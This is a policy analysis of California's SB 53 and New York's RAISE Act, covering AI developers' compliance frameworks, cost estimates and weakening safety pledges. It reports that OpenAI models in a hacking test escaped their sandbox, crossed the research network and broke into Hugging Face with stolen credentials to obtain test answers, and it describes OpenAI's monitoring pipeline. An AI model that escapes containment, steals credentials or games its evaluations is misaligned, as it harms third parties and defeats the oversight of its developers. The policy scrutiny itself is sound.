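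Anthropic said it would use a new framework to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, including where it went beyond the law. Gallagher of The Midas Project, a critic, called the compliance document "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The SaferAI researchers also judged the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive, and chose to grade it for that reason. Anthropic was right that the new framework grew out of its earlier practices, but California can hold the company only to that framework and not to its more detailed voluntary promises.

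SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could cover a false claim about a voluntary policy.

OpenAI took longer, publishing its compliance document on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect (OpenAI, 2026). Like Anthropic, it kept its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that go beyond the law. It is unclear which document OpenAI treated as its legal framework before then, although in February it defended its conduct by interpreting the Preparedness Framework.

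OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the law closely. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and describes OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. It includes a response plan for safety incidents, with a step for deciding whether the company must report them. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and to reassess the framework every year, as the law requires. The framework also describes how OpenAI secures model weights, including encryption, approval by more than one person and staff screening. Staff screening at least begins to fill the gap on insider threats that Wang and colleagues had found.

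OpenAI's wording on internal use looks narrower than the law's. Its framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. SB 53 lists that risk as just one example of the dangers from internal use that a framework must address. OpenAI could reply that its Preparedness Framework deals with the other dangers, but then it would be relying on a document it describes as separate from its legal obligations. This wording would be a good place for the state to start if it wanted to challenge the framework on its text alone.

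xAI made the boldest claim. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and stated in it that the document "complies with" SB 53. Of the statements by these five developers, this comes closest to a plain assertion that a document meets the law. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that no procedure at xAI connected a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy. If the institute was right, xAI's claim was doubtful, though the company revised the framework on 30 June 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

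Google DeepMind did not write a separate compliance document, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the updated policy. The reviewer found the new version clearer about when Google reassesses a changed model, and stricter on security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's SB 53 announcement in a footnote. If this is Google's framework under SB 53, California can enforce any promise in it that goes further than the law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this by writing separate compliance documents.

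According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's framework also became more detailed about how the company identifies risks and models threats, and added provisions on loss of control. The institute did not say which of these changes Meta made because of SB 53.

All five companies' new documents differed from their earlier ones more in legal status than in the subjects they covered. The law gave companies a reason to decide which promises they were willing to have enforced, and at least two were unwilling to include all the promises they had already made.

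### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint in February 2026 was an early test of that new legal status. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" rating for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a model with that rating.

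The Midas Project said that a "high" cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only when the rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in this model, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts.

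OpenAI weakened its own case by telling Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" when it had tried to clarify that wording only in the safety report it published with the model. It weakened its case further by acknowledging that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous, and Gallagher reported that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

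Ambiguity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not be a complete defense. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but the account of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no such exception to the duty to follow one's own framework. A court that read the framework as the Midas Project does could find a violation even if OpenAI had honestly misread its own policy. OpenAI could probably have avoided the problem by changing the framework before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it when they need to.

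OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher, who wrote more than a month later, reported any official action. The allegation is serious but unresolved. It shows the limits of checking only whether the right documents exist, because OpenAI had a framework, a risk rating and a system card but still could not show critics that it had followed its own rules.

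A similar complaint would be harder to make today because a critic would have more difficulty finding a specific safeguard that OpenAI was legally bound to apply. The company's declared framework under SB 53 is now the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to each model and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

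In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test.

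KQED said in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI did not have to report the escape to California. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI may well have had no duty to report, but the definition in the bill makes this less certain than KQED suggests.

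No injuries from the breach have been reported, and nothing in the accounts of it suggests property damage near $1 billion. That rules out three of the four kinds of incident in the definition set out by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection: harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control and theft of weights, which both count only if they cause death or injury. The only kind left is a model's deception of its own developer, which doesn't require injury.

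The exclusion for evaluations belongs to this category alone, and it is narrower than KQED's description. It applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behavior is deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and in KQED's words, the models "were not told to leave the building". A test of Anthropic's Mythos model fits the exclusion better. A researcher asked an early version to escape from its closed environment, although Mythos then went further than asked.

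The case for a report depends mainly on whether OpenAI's models deceived OpenAI. Exploiting a software flaw defeats a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone, and the models reportedly used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, which is not the developer. But the models were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, and stolen answers would have misled the company about what the models could do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the models worked together through messaging boards without human involvement. If they concealed this from OpenAI, the case for a report would be stronger.

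The increase in catastrophic risk is easier to argue, because the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe. On the public facts, OpenAI had a respectable argument for not reporting the breach, but a cautious lawyer would have advised reporting it anyway. New York's law has a shorter deadline but uses the same definition, so it would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

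The bill provides for incidents involving unreleased models by requiring the state's reporting form to cover whether an incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". The breach fell outside the clearest parts of the definition because it caused no physical injury or enormous damage, not because one of the models was still unreleased.

The state may also have learned of the breach in other ways. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal use of these models, it would also have to summarize that assessment in its regular confidential submissions to the Office of Emergency Services.

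Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the law exempts both incident reports and these summaries from public records requests. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment, though others may have had incidents they didn't disclose. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized annual figures on the incidents it reviews.

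## What compliance adds in cost and delay

A developer whose practice already closely matched the two laws still has some compliance costs, and their size depends on which costs are counted. The gross cost of a law is everything a company spends on the activities the law requires, including those it would have done anyway. The marginal cost is only the additional spending, delay or risk that the law causes. If a company spends $50 million a year on tests that its framework promises, and would have run the same tests without the law, the gross cost is at least $50 million a year and the marginal cost of the testing is zero.

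SB 53 and the RAISE Act can cost a developer in four ways:

- safety work itself, such as testing models, building safeguards and protecting model weights;
- writing and filing, which turns that work into a framework, transparency reports, risk summaries and incident reports;
- legal exposure, meaning possible fines and the lawyers a company pays to avoid them;
- lost freedom to change course, because a company must keep its published practices or explain in public why it dropped them.

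A developer's claim that it already met the requirements is relevant only to how much safety work, writing and filing the laws add. A company that has long published system cards has less to write, but that record doesn't reduce the fines it now faces for mistakes that previously carried none. The record also doesn't show what the company would like to be free to do next year.

### Estimates of the paperwork

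Neither state appears to have published an estimate of what developers would spend. In August, California's Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) counted only the state's own costs. The state Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 also provides for, would cost another $2.5 million. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated these figures in September, but they were out of date by then because legislators had removed the audits and moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services.

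The best-known estimate of a developer's compliance costs comes from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In June 2025 he had several leading language models read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Rinehart described the first-year burden as "effectively requiring a full-time employee". At 2,000 working hours a year, the first-year range equals about half to nearly one and a half full-time jobs.

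This method is weak because no company had yet complied with a law of this kind, so the models had no records of how long the work takes. Rinehart had tried it three months earlier on other rules, asking each model to play a compliance officer. One was a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, about four times ChatGPT's estimate of 280, and Grok estimated 380. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) called all his estimates "heroic" and offered the models' answers as a gut check. He also wrote that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the government did, but for this rule only Claude's estimate was much higher than the official figure of 333 hours per company. Grok's was close to it, and ChatGPT's was lower.

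The official figure also has problems. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart divided that total by 15, but if the rule covered only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours on average. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office that found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

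The RAISE estimate is also for the earlier, stricter bill. The final act dropped that bill's audits and deployment ban, so compliance should take fewer hours. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the amendments added the transparency report and the registration system, so compliance could still take more hours than Rinehart's upper figure.

More importantly, Rinehart estimated the total hours compliance would take, without subtracting the work companies already put into frameworks and system cards. His estimate therefore can't confirm or refute the assurance he quoted from Bores that most companies would have to change little.

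CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign the EU Code of Practice to have less administrative work than companies that prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But it also says that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", which suggests that following it takes a good deal of new safety work. No public estimate of what that work costs seems to exist. SB 53 adds little cost if the Code is counted first, because a developer can reuse for California much of the work it has already done for Europe. If SB 53 were counted first, the shared work would be part of its cost, and the Code would add less.

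Writing and filing may also get cheaper. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI progress will reduce the cost of some compliance tasks. It suggests that legislators could write rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, which would also reduce large firms' advantage over start-ups. Frontier developers are well placed to benefit because they build the tools. The paper acknowledges that regulation can stay expensive after the paperwork is automated, and its argument gives no reason to expect smaller fines.

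### A worked example

This estimate is for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the main duties, because a fixed cost takes up the largest share of revenue at the smallest companies subject to them. Each hour of work is valued at $300. That is well above the official wages Rinehart reported, which were $42.67 for compliance officers and about $100 for lawyers, but frontier developers pay far more than the average employer. The estimate also assumes that one set of documents can serve both states.

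At the top of Rinehart's range, 2,810 hours cost $843,000, or 0.17 percent of revenue. If the company had already done 80 percent of the work, 562 hours would remain, costing $168,600, or 0.03 percent of revenue. The 80 percent is an assumption, but it is plausible for a company with a mature framework and regular system cards. Such a company would still need new procedures for incident reports, risk summaries and New York's registration.

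New York's fee is harder to estimate because the New York State Senate's text divides the cost of administering the act among large developers in "pro rata shares" without giving an amount or a formula. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on its part of SB 53. If New York's office costs the same and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year, more than twice what the company with a framework spends on the additional writing. A company of this size would pay much less under a formula based on revenue, but a larger office would raise the fee for every company.

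Legal exposure can be counted in the cost as an expected penalty, the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. A company that broke its own framework could violate both laws at once and owe each state up to $1 million for a first violation. If the chance of paying both maximum fines were 5 percent a year, the expected penalty would be $100,000 a year.

A company without a framework would have to do all the writing. It would also be more likely to make mistakes because it is inexperienced, so the table assumes a 20 percent chance of the same fines. For such a company, the table adds ten safety staff, each working 2,000 hours a year at the same hourly rate.

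| First-year cost | Company with a framework | Company without a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and filing | $168,600 | $843,000 |
| Share of New York's office | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected fines | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| New safety staff | None | $6,000,000 |
| Total | $668,600 | $7,643,000 |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.13% | 1.5% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of eleven, mostly because of staff costs, and neither law requires a company to hire those staff. A developer could publish a thin framework, promise little and keep its cost near 0.33 percent of revenue, though New York's demand for detail makes that riskier there. The claim that the laws cost almost nothing is therefore most accurate for companies that already had safety teams or decide to do the minimum, and least accurate for a developer that starts from nothing and tries to do the job properly.

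The result for the company with a framework doesn't depend much on the assumption that it had already done 80 percent of the work. If it had done only half, its total would be $921,500, or 0.18 percent of revenue. If it had $10 billion in revenue, the original total would be less than 0.01 percent of that. An estimate from outside Rinehart's method provides a rough check. Peko Wan, who runs the crypto-payments company Pundi X, thought the federal reporting rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Her company doesn't develop frontier AI, and trade groups had reason to welcome a high number, but even her upper figure is below the $843,000 in the table.

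Legal exposure is the least certain cost. California's law sets a maximum fine "per violation" without saying how to count violations, so a company that made the same mistake with several releases might face several fines. A long dispute could also cost more than the penalty, since about 3,300 hours of legal work at $300 an hour would equal a $1 million fine. But only the attorney general can sue for these fines in California, and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. New York also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. California's whistleblower rules do allow private suits, and if the company loses, a court can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

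The table omits the cost of a company losing the freedom to change its practices, because nobody can estimate it without knowing which practice the company will one day want to drop. That cost is zero if the company never wants to drop one, but it could exceed everything in the table if the company comes to regard an expensive safeguard as useless.

### Whether the laws hold back a release

A delay could matter more than any of these sums, because a developer loses sales and reputation each week it holds back a finished model. But neither law requires a developer to wait for official approval. The transparency report must appear "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish its system card with the model. Some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, say the report must come before deployment, which is stricter than the text.

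The rule's deadline doesn't affect companies that already publish on time, but it can still delay a company that is late with its paperwork. Google, which published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, would now have to finish the card sooner or hold such a model back.

The developer's own framework could cause a longer delay. If the developer promises in it to have a safeguard in place before release, releasing the model without that safeguard breaks the law. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a promise of this kind.

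A company in that position could change its framework instead. SB 53 requires it to publish the change within 30 days, but doesn't require it to wait before releasing the model. If the company released the model while the old promise was still on its website, though, it could face a charge of misleading the public about its compliance. Publishing the change first is safer, and might take a day or two if the company already agrees on its reasons.

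Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use run on their own schedules and don't hold up a release.

New York's registration comes closest to a license, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without it. But the disclosure statement covers the whole company, so the company doesn't need a new one for each model, and the act doesn't require it to wait for the office's approval after filing. A company must file again when the information changes materially. Since a privately held developer has to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, a funding round that brings in a large investor could require a new statement. Forgetting to file it might put the company in breach, but a full year of daily fines would total at most $365,000, which is unlikely to make a frontier developer switch off its models.

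New York could add delay later, because the amended act gives the Department of Financial Services what Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad rulemaking authority. If the department required developers to submit their reports a month before release, it would create a waiting period that the statute lacks, but it is unclear whether its authority extends that far. The deployment ban that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been a more serious obstacle, because a developer unsure whether a court would find its model unreasonably risky might have waited for months.

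### What OpenAI's security controls cost

The largest costs and delays that a developer has publicly described in this area came from security work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said that higher security standards for training and testing had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The remark was about the aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face, but Fortune later quoted it in a story about OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53, where a reader could easily take it for a complaint about regulation.

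Immediately after that incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each affected project to decide whether it could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later said it had delayed its largest planned run of this type longer, until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework.

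The new monitoring is also expensive. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it checks, though the figure varies widely. At that rate, a company that spent $100 million a year running the models it monitored would spend about $20 million on monitoring, more than 20 times the highest figure for writing and filing in the example above. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use of the model that involves tools, which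 it said came "with significant compute cost."

SB 53 did not specifically require any of these measures. Its duties to describe weight security and internal risks don't mention isolated test environments, continuous monitoring or a pause in training. OpenAI attributed the controls to the Hugging Face incident and to the warning signs about Astra under its own Preparedness Framework. In another post that month, it compared its response to the precautions it took in June 2025, when its models were approaching the framework's high level for biology and SB 53 was still a bill. Three days after describing the cost, OpenAI asked California to legally require monitoring during training and evaluation, which suggests that the law did not already do so.

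SB 53 may have had some indirect influence, because OpenAI must follow its Frontier Governance Framework, which promises "appropriate safety mitigations", and after July it would have struggled to call its old controls appropriate. But OpenAI had just broken into another company's systems, which was reason enough to act, and it chose the controls and the length of the pause itself. Most of the expense should therefore be counted as safety work, and SB 53 probably added almost nothing to it.

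If California granted OpenAI's request for a duty to monitor, companies without a monitoring system would have to build one. OpenAI already pays for its monitoring, so the duty would add little to its costs, though it would no longer be free to stop. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, because newer companies would need more safety staff and technology. He also thought that the protections might be necessary. The duty would affect fewer companies if it applied only above the $500 million revenue threshold than if legislators extended it to every frontier developer, as they did with the present transparency report.

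Any law that copies one company's existing practice is cheap for that company to comply with and expensive for its competitors.

### Competition with Chinese developers

In his August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane argued that state rules could help China. He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to follow American state laws and would benefit from "regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine how the Space Race would have gone if rules had slowed California's aerospace industry.

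This would be true of SB 53 and the RAISE Act only if the laws slowed American developers enough to matter, and the cost evidence suggests that they don't. If we assume, very crudely, that a company's progress is proportional to its spending and that it spends as much as it earns, the company with a framework in the example above would lose 0.13 percent of a year's progress, or about 12 hours. The company without one would lose between five and six days, nearly all of it because of the new safety staff, and would presumably get some safety in return. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident affected only part of its training but was still a far longer interruption than either law is likely to cause.

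Lehane made a similar concession in the letter itself when he asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". That request is hard to reconcile with the idea that those requirements would make the larger companies lose their lead over China.

He was probably right that California would find it hard to enforce its law against a company in China. Neither law exempts foreign developers, but a company with no American offices or assets has little reason to fear a fine. That gives Chinese companies an advantage only if complying is a significant burden for American ones. The laws may slightly help American developers, since a company that has to describe how it protects its model weights has a reason to protect them better. Stolen weights would help a Chinese rival more than a late system card would.

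None of this refutes Lehane's argument, which was about inconsistent standards across many states. When he wrote, SB 53 still included audits and New York's legislature had passed its deployment ban. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the unamended RAISE Act could create "meaningfully different compliance regimes on opposite coasts". New York then copied most of California's text, and the low estimates above depend on that. A company can handle the remaining difference in incident deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

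Future state laws might be harder to comply with together. If states merely add duties, a developer can meet the strictest version of each and reuse most of its work. If they require different tests of the same model, or audits by different methods, it has to repeat the work for each state. A law that let a state block a release could cause the longest delays. At the crude rate used above, a three-month delay to a single major model would set a company back about 180 times as far as a year of compliance with both present laws. Lehane's warning is a reasonable argument against laws of that kind, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act provide almost no evidence for it.

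## Whether the practices would have lasted without the laws

The benefits and burdens of SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on what developers would have done without them. If a developer would have kept publishing its framework and system cards anyway, requiring it to do so gives the public nothing extra and adds little work beyond paperwork. If it would have stopped, the public gets those documents because of the requirement, and the developer loses whatever it hoped to gain by withholding them.

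### An example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B are about to release competing models, and each would earn $100 million if both published their full test results. A developer that publishes less saves $5 million in testing and writing. If its rival publishes in full, it also takes $15 million of business from the rival, because customers see alarming results only from the rival. The table gives the profits in millions of dollars.

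| | B publishes in full | B publishes less |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes in full | A 100, B 100 | A 85, B 120 |
| A publishes less | A 120, B 85 | A 105, B 105 |

Whatever B does, A earns $20 million more by publishing less. B is in the same position, so both publish less. Now suppose a law requires full publication, and a developer that disobeys can expect to lose $30 million. Publishing less would then leave either developer $10 million worse off, so both publish in full. Compared with having no law, the public gains two full sets of results and each developer loses $5 million.

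If customers instead punished secrecy, so that publishing less always lost a developer money, both developers would publish in full without a law, and the law would add no disclosure or cost.

The example uses hypothetical numbers, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. Bores's story of Company A and Company B is also only an illustration, although he added that real developers were already shortening their safety evaluations.

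In the example, the expected loss must exceed $20 million to change either developer's choice, but California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. A developer with this much to gain would rather pay the fine, unless the state found many violations or the breach drove away customers and staff. A fine of that size is more likely to deter a violation that gains the company little, as publishing a system card a few weeks late might.

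### Promises that became weaker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025 while SB 53 was still a bill, lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

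Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" under the clause. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), immediately followed by the conditions for doing so. The conditions make the clause less alarming than the sentence alone suggests, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of them. It could still lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful developer. The clause permits this but doesn't show that OpenAI has ever done it.

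The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It had previously described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not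 yet matched. Otherwise, it may continue.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and that developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

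A second reason was that tests could not show whether a model had become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models existed by the time the trials ended. Anthropic also thought that some of the strongest safeguards were beyond what any company could provide alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

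Once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic's old policy required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and turned the formal case into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic thus relaxed the requirement when it was close to applying, though it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

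In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They wrote that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the pledge look more binding than it was.

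Anthropic's old policy had always contained an exception. The first version limited it to an "extreme emergency". The second, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025.

Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favorably because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its safeguards and promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall assessment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. It also published a list of safety goals, although it sets the goals and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund argued that a company worried about acting alone should press harder for regulation, and Anthropic was doing so by June.

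Later revisions strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it narrowed its guarantee of fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but it also required itself to disclose redactions publicly. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to, a much weaker statement than the old pledge.

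Google DeepMind mostly strengthened its policy. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company added harmful manipulation to its list of risks in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. In April 2026 it introduced lower thresholds that trigger an assessment when a model could cause significant but not yet severe harm. One covers models that can evade basic oversight, and Google promised to assess such models periodically, including their risky uses inside the company.

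Google's April framework also takes rivals into account. When Google DeepMind decides whether it can release a model that could be misused, it may consider whether similar public models "have few mitigations", in which case its own release probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the passage doesn't require Google to announce such a judgment or to stay more protective than its rivals.

Meta's direction is less clear. The additions that the Future of Life Institute found in its framework don't establish whether Meta also loosened anything.

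These revisions support the general claim that competition weakens promises, but they provide less support for Anthropic's specific warning, when it endorsed SB 53, that companies would disclose less. Anthropic later promised more disclosure but dropped a promise to stop, which neither state law requires. The late and missing system cards of 2025 are better evidence that disclosure was unreliable.

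Nobody can observe what companies would have disclosed in 2026 without the laws, because SB 53 and the EU Code already applied. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what SB 53 and the Code require developers to send to regulators. But SB 53 keeps the summaries that developers send to regulators confidential, so Anthropic went beyond the law by publishing its reports. On this evidence, the leading developers would probably have kept publishing frameworks for some time, while their reports on new models would have stayed less dependable.

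### What SB 53 can hold in place

SB 53 gives some practices much more protection than others.

| Practice | How a large developer can end it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework, and a report with each new model | It can't do so lawfully while the law covers it |
| A safeguard promised in its legal framework | Change the framework, then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
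| A safeguard promised only in a separate voluntary policy | Change the policy; the 30-day rule doesn't apply |

A developer whose framework promises outside testing for biological risks could change the framework to say that its own staff will do the testing, and publish its reasons. It could lawfully justify the change by saying that its competitors don't use outside testers. The developer would still have to describe its approach to outside assessment, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

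The law therefore relies on the public to embarrass companies that back away from their commitments. Anthropic's February revision suggests that this pressure has a limited effect. After readers pointed out unclear wording, the company clarified in April that it remained free to pause, but it did not restore the pledge.

SB 53 did not require Anthropic to explain that revision, because the framework Anthropic maintains under the law is a separate document. In December, Anthropic had written that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning commitments. Anthropic disclosed voluntarily that it was abandoning its pledge. Even if the pledge had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and its reasons.

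A developer can also write its framework from the start to allow weaker safeguards when rivals have few. Using that exception doesn't change the framework, so the 30-day rule doesn't apply. This matters most for Google, which appears to use its main policy as its legal framework. Google would still have to summarize its risk assessment in the new model's transparency report, but it could do so without making clear that it had lowered its standard because of a rival's conduct.

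### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

SB 53 could also make frameworks worse. A company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to replace it with a vague one, or to make no promise. The public could then have less information than when the promises were voluntary, and the state would have little to enforce.

Anthropic and OpenAI promise fewer specific safeguards in the documents they wrote for SB 53 than in their voluntary policies, which fits this prediction. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a commentary on these policies, says OpenAI's document puts the company's earlier safety work into "a more legal and systemic-risk vocabulary".

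The separate documents also have a more innocent explanation. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about harm to thousands of people. Both companies needed to cover smaller disasters for California, and Anthropic said it wanted to keep its voluntary policy focused on the most important measures. This doesn't explain why the companies left detailed safeguards out of the new documents.

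Google's example shows that the split was avoidable. It tightened its main framework after SB 53 took effect and apparently wrote no separate document. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes that choice. The framework still leaves Google plenty of discretion, letting it bring in outside experts "as needed" and depart from its recommended security level if it judges other protection adequate. The review also criticizes the new governance section for not identifying who can block a deployment.

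Most frameworks already said that companies "may consider" important steps before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused all of the vague wording. Fear of a fine also doesn't explain well why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, because California can't directly enforce the policy that contained it. Gallagher described a different pressure, from investors and suppliers of computing power who may not tolerate safety promises that reduce returns. He saw signs of this pressure in Holden Karnofsky's account of the policy revision, which Karnofsky led at Anthropic.

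The evidence so far supports a narrower version of the objection. SB 53 did not lead Anthropic and OpenAI to withdraw their detailed voluntary policies, but the companies left many of the promises in them unenforceable by the state. This makes the law easier for both companies to comply with and less useful to the public. The minimum standards that Gounardes proposed for New York would limit the problem, because a company could no longer comply by publishing a framework that promised almost nothing.
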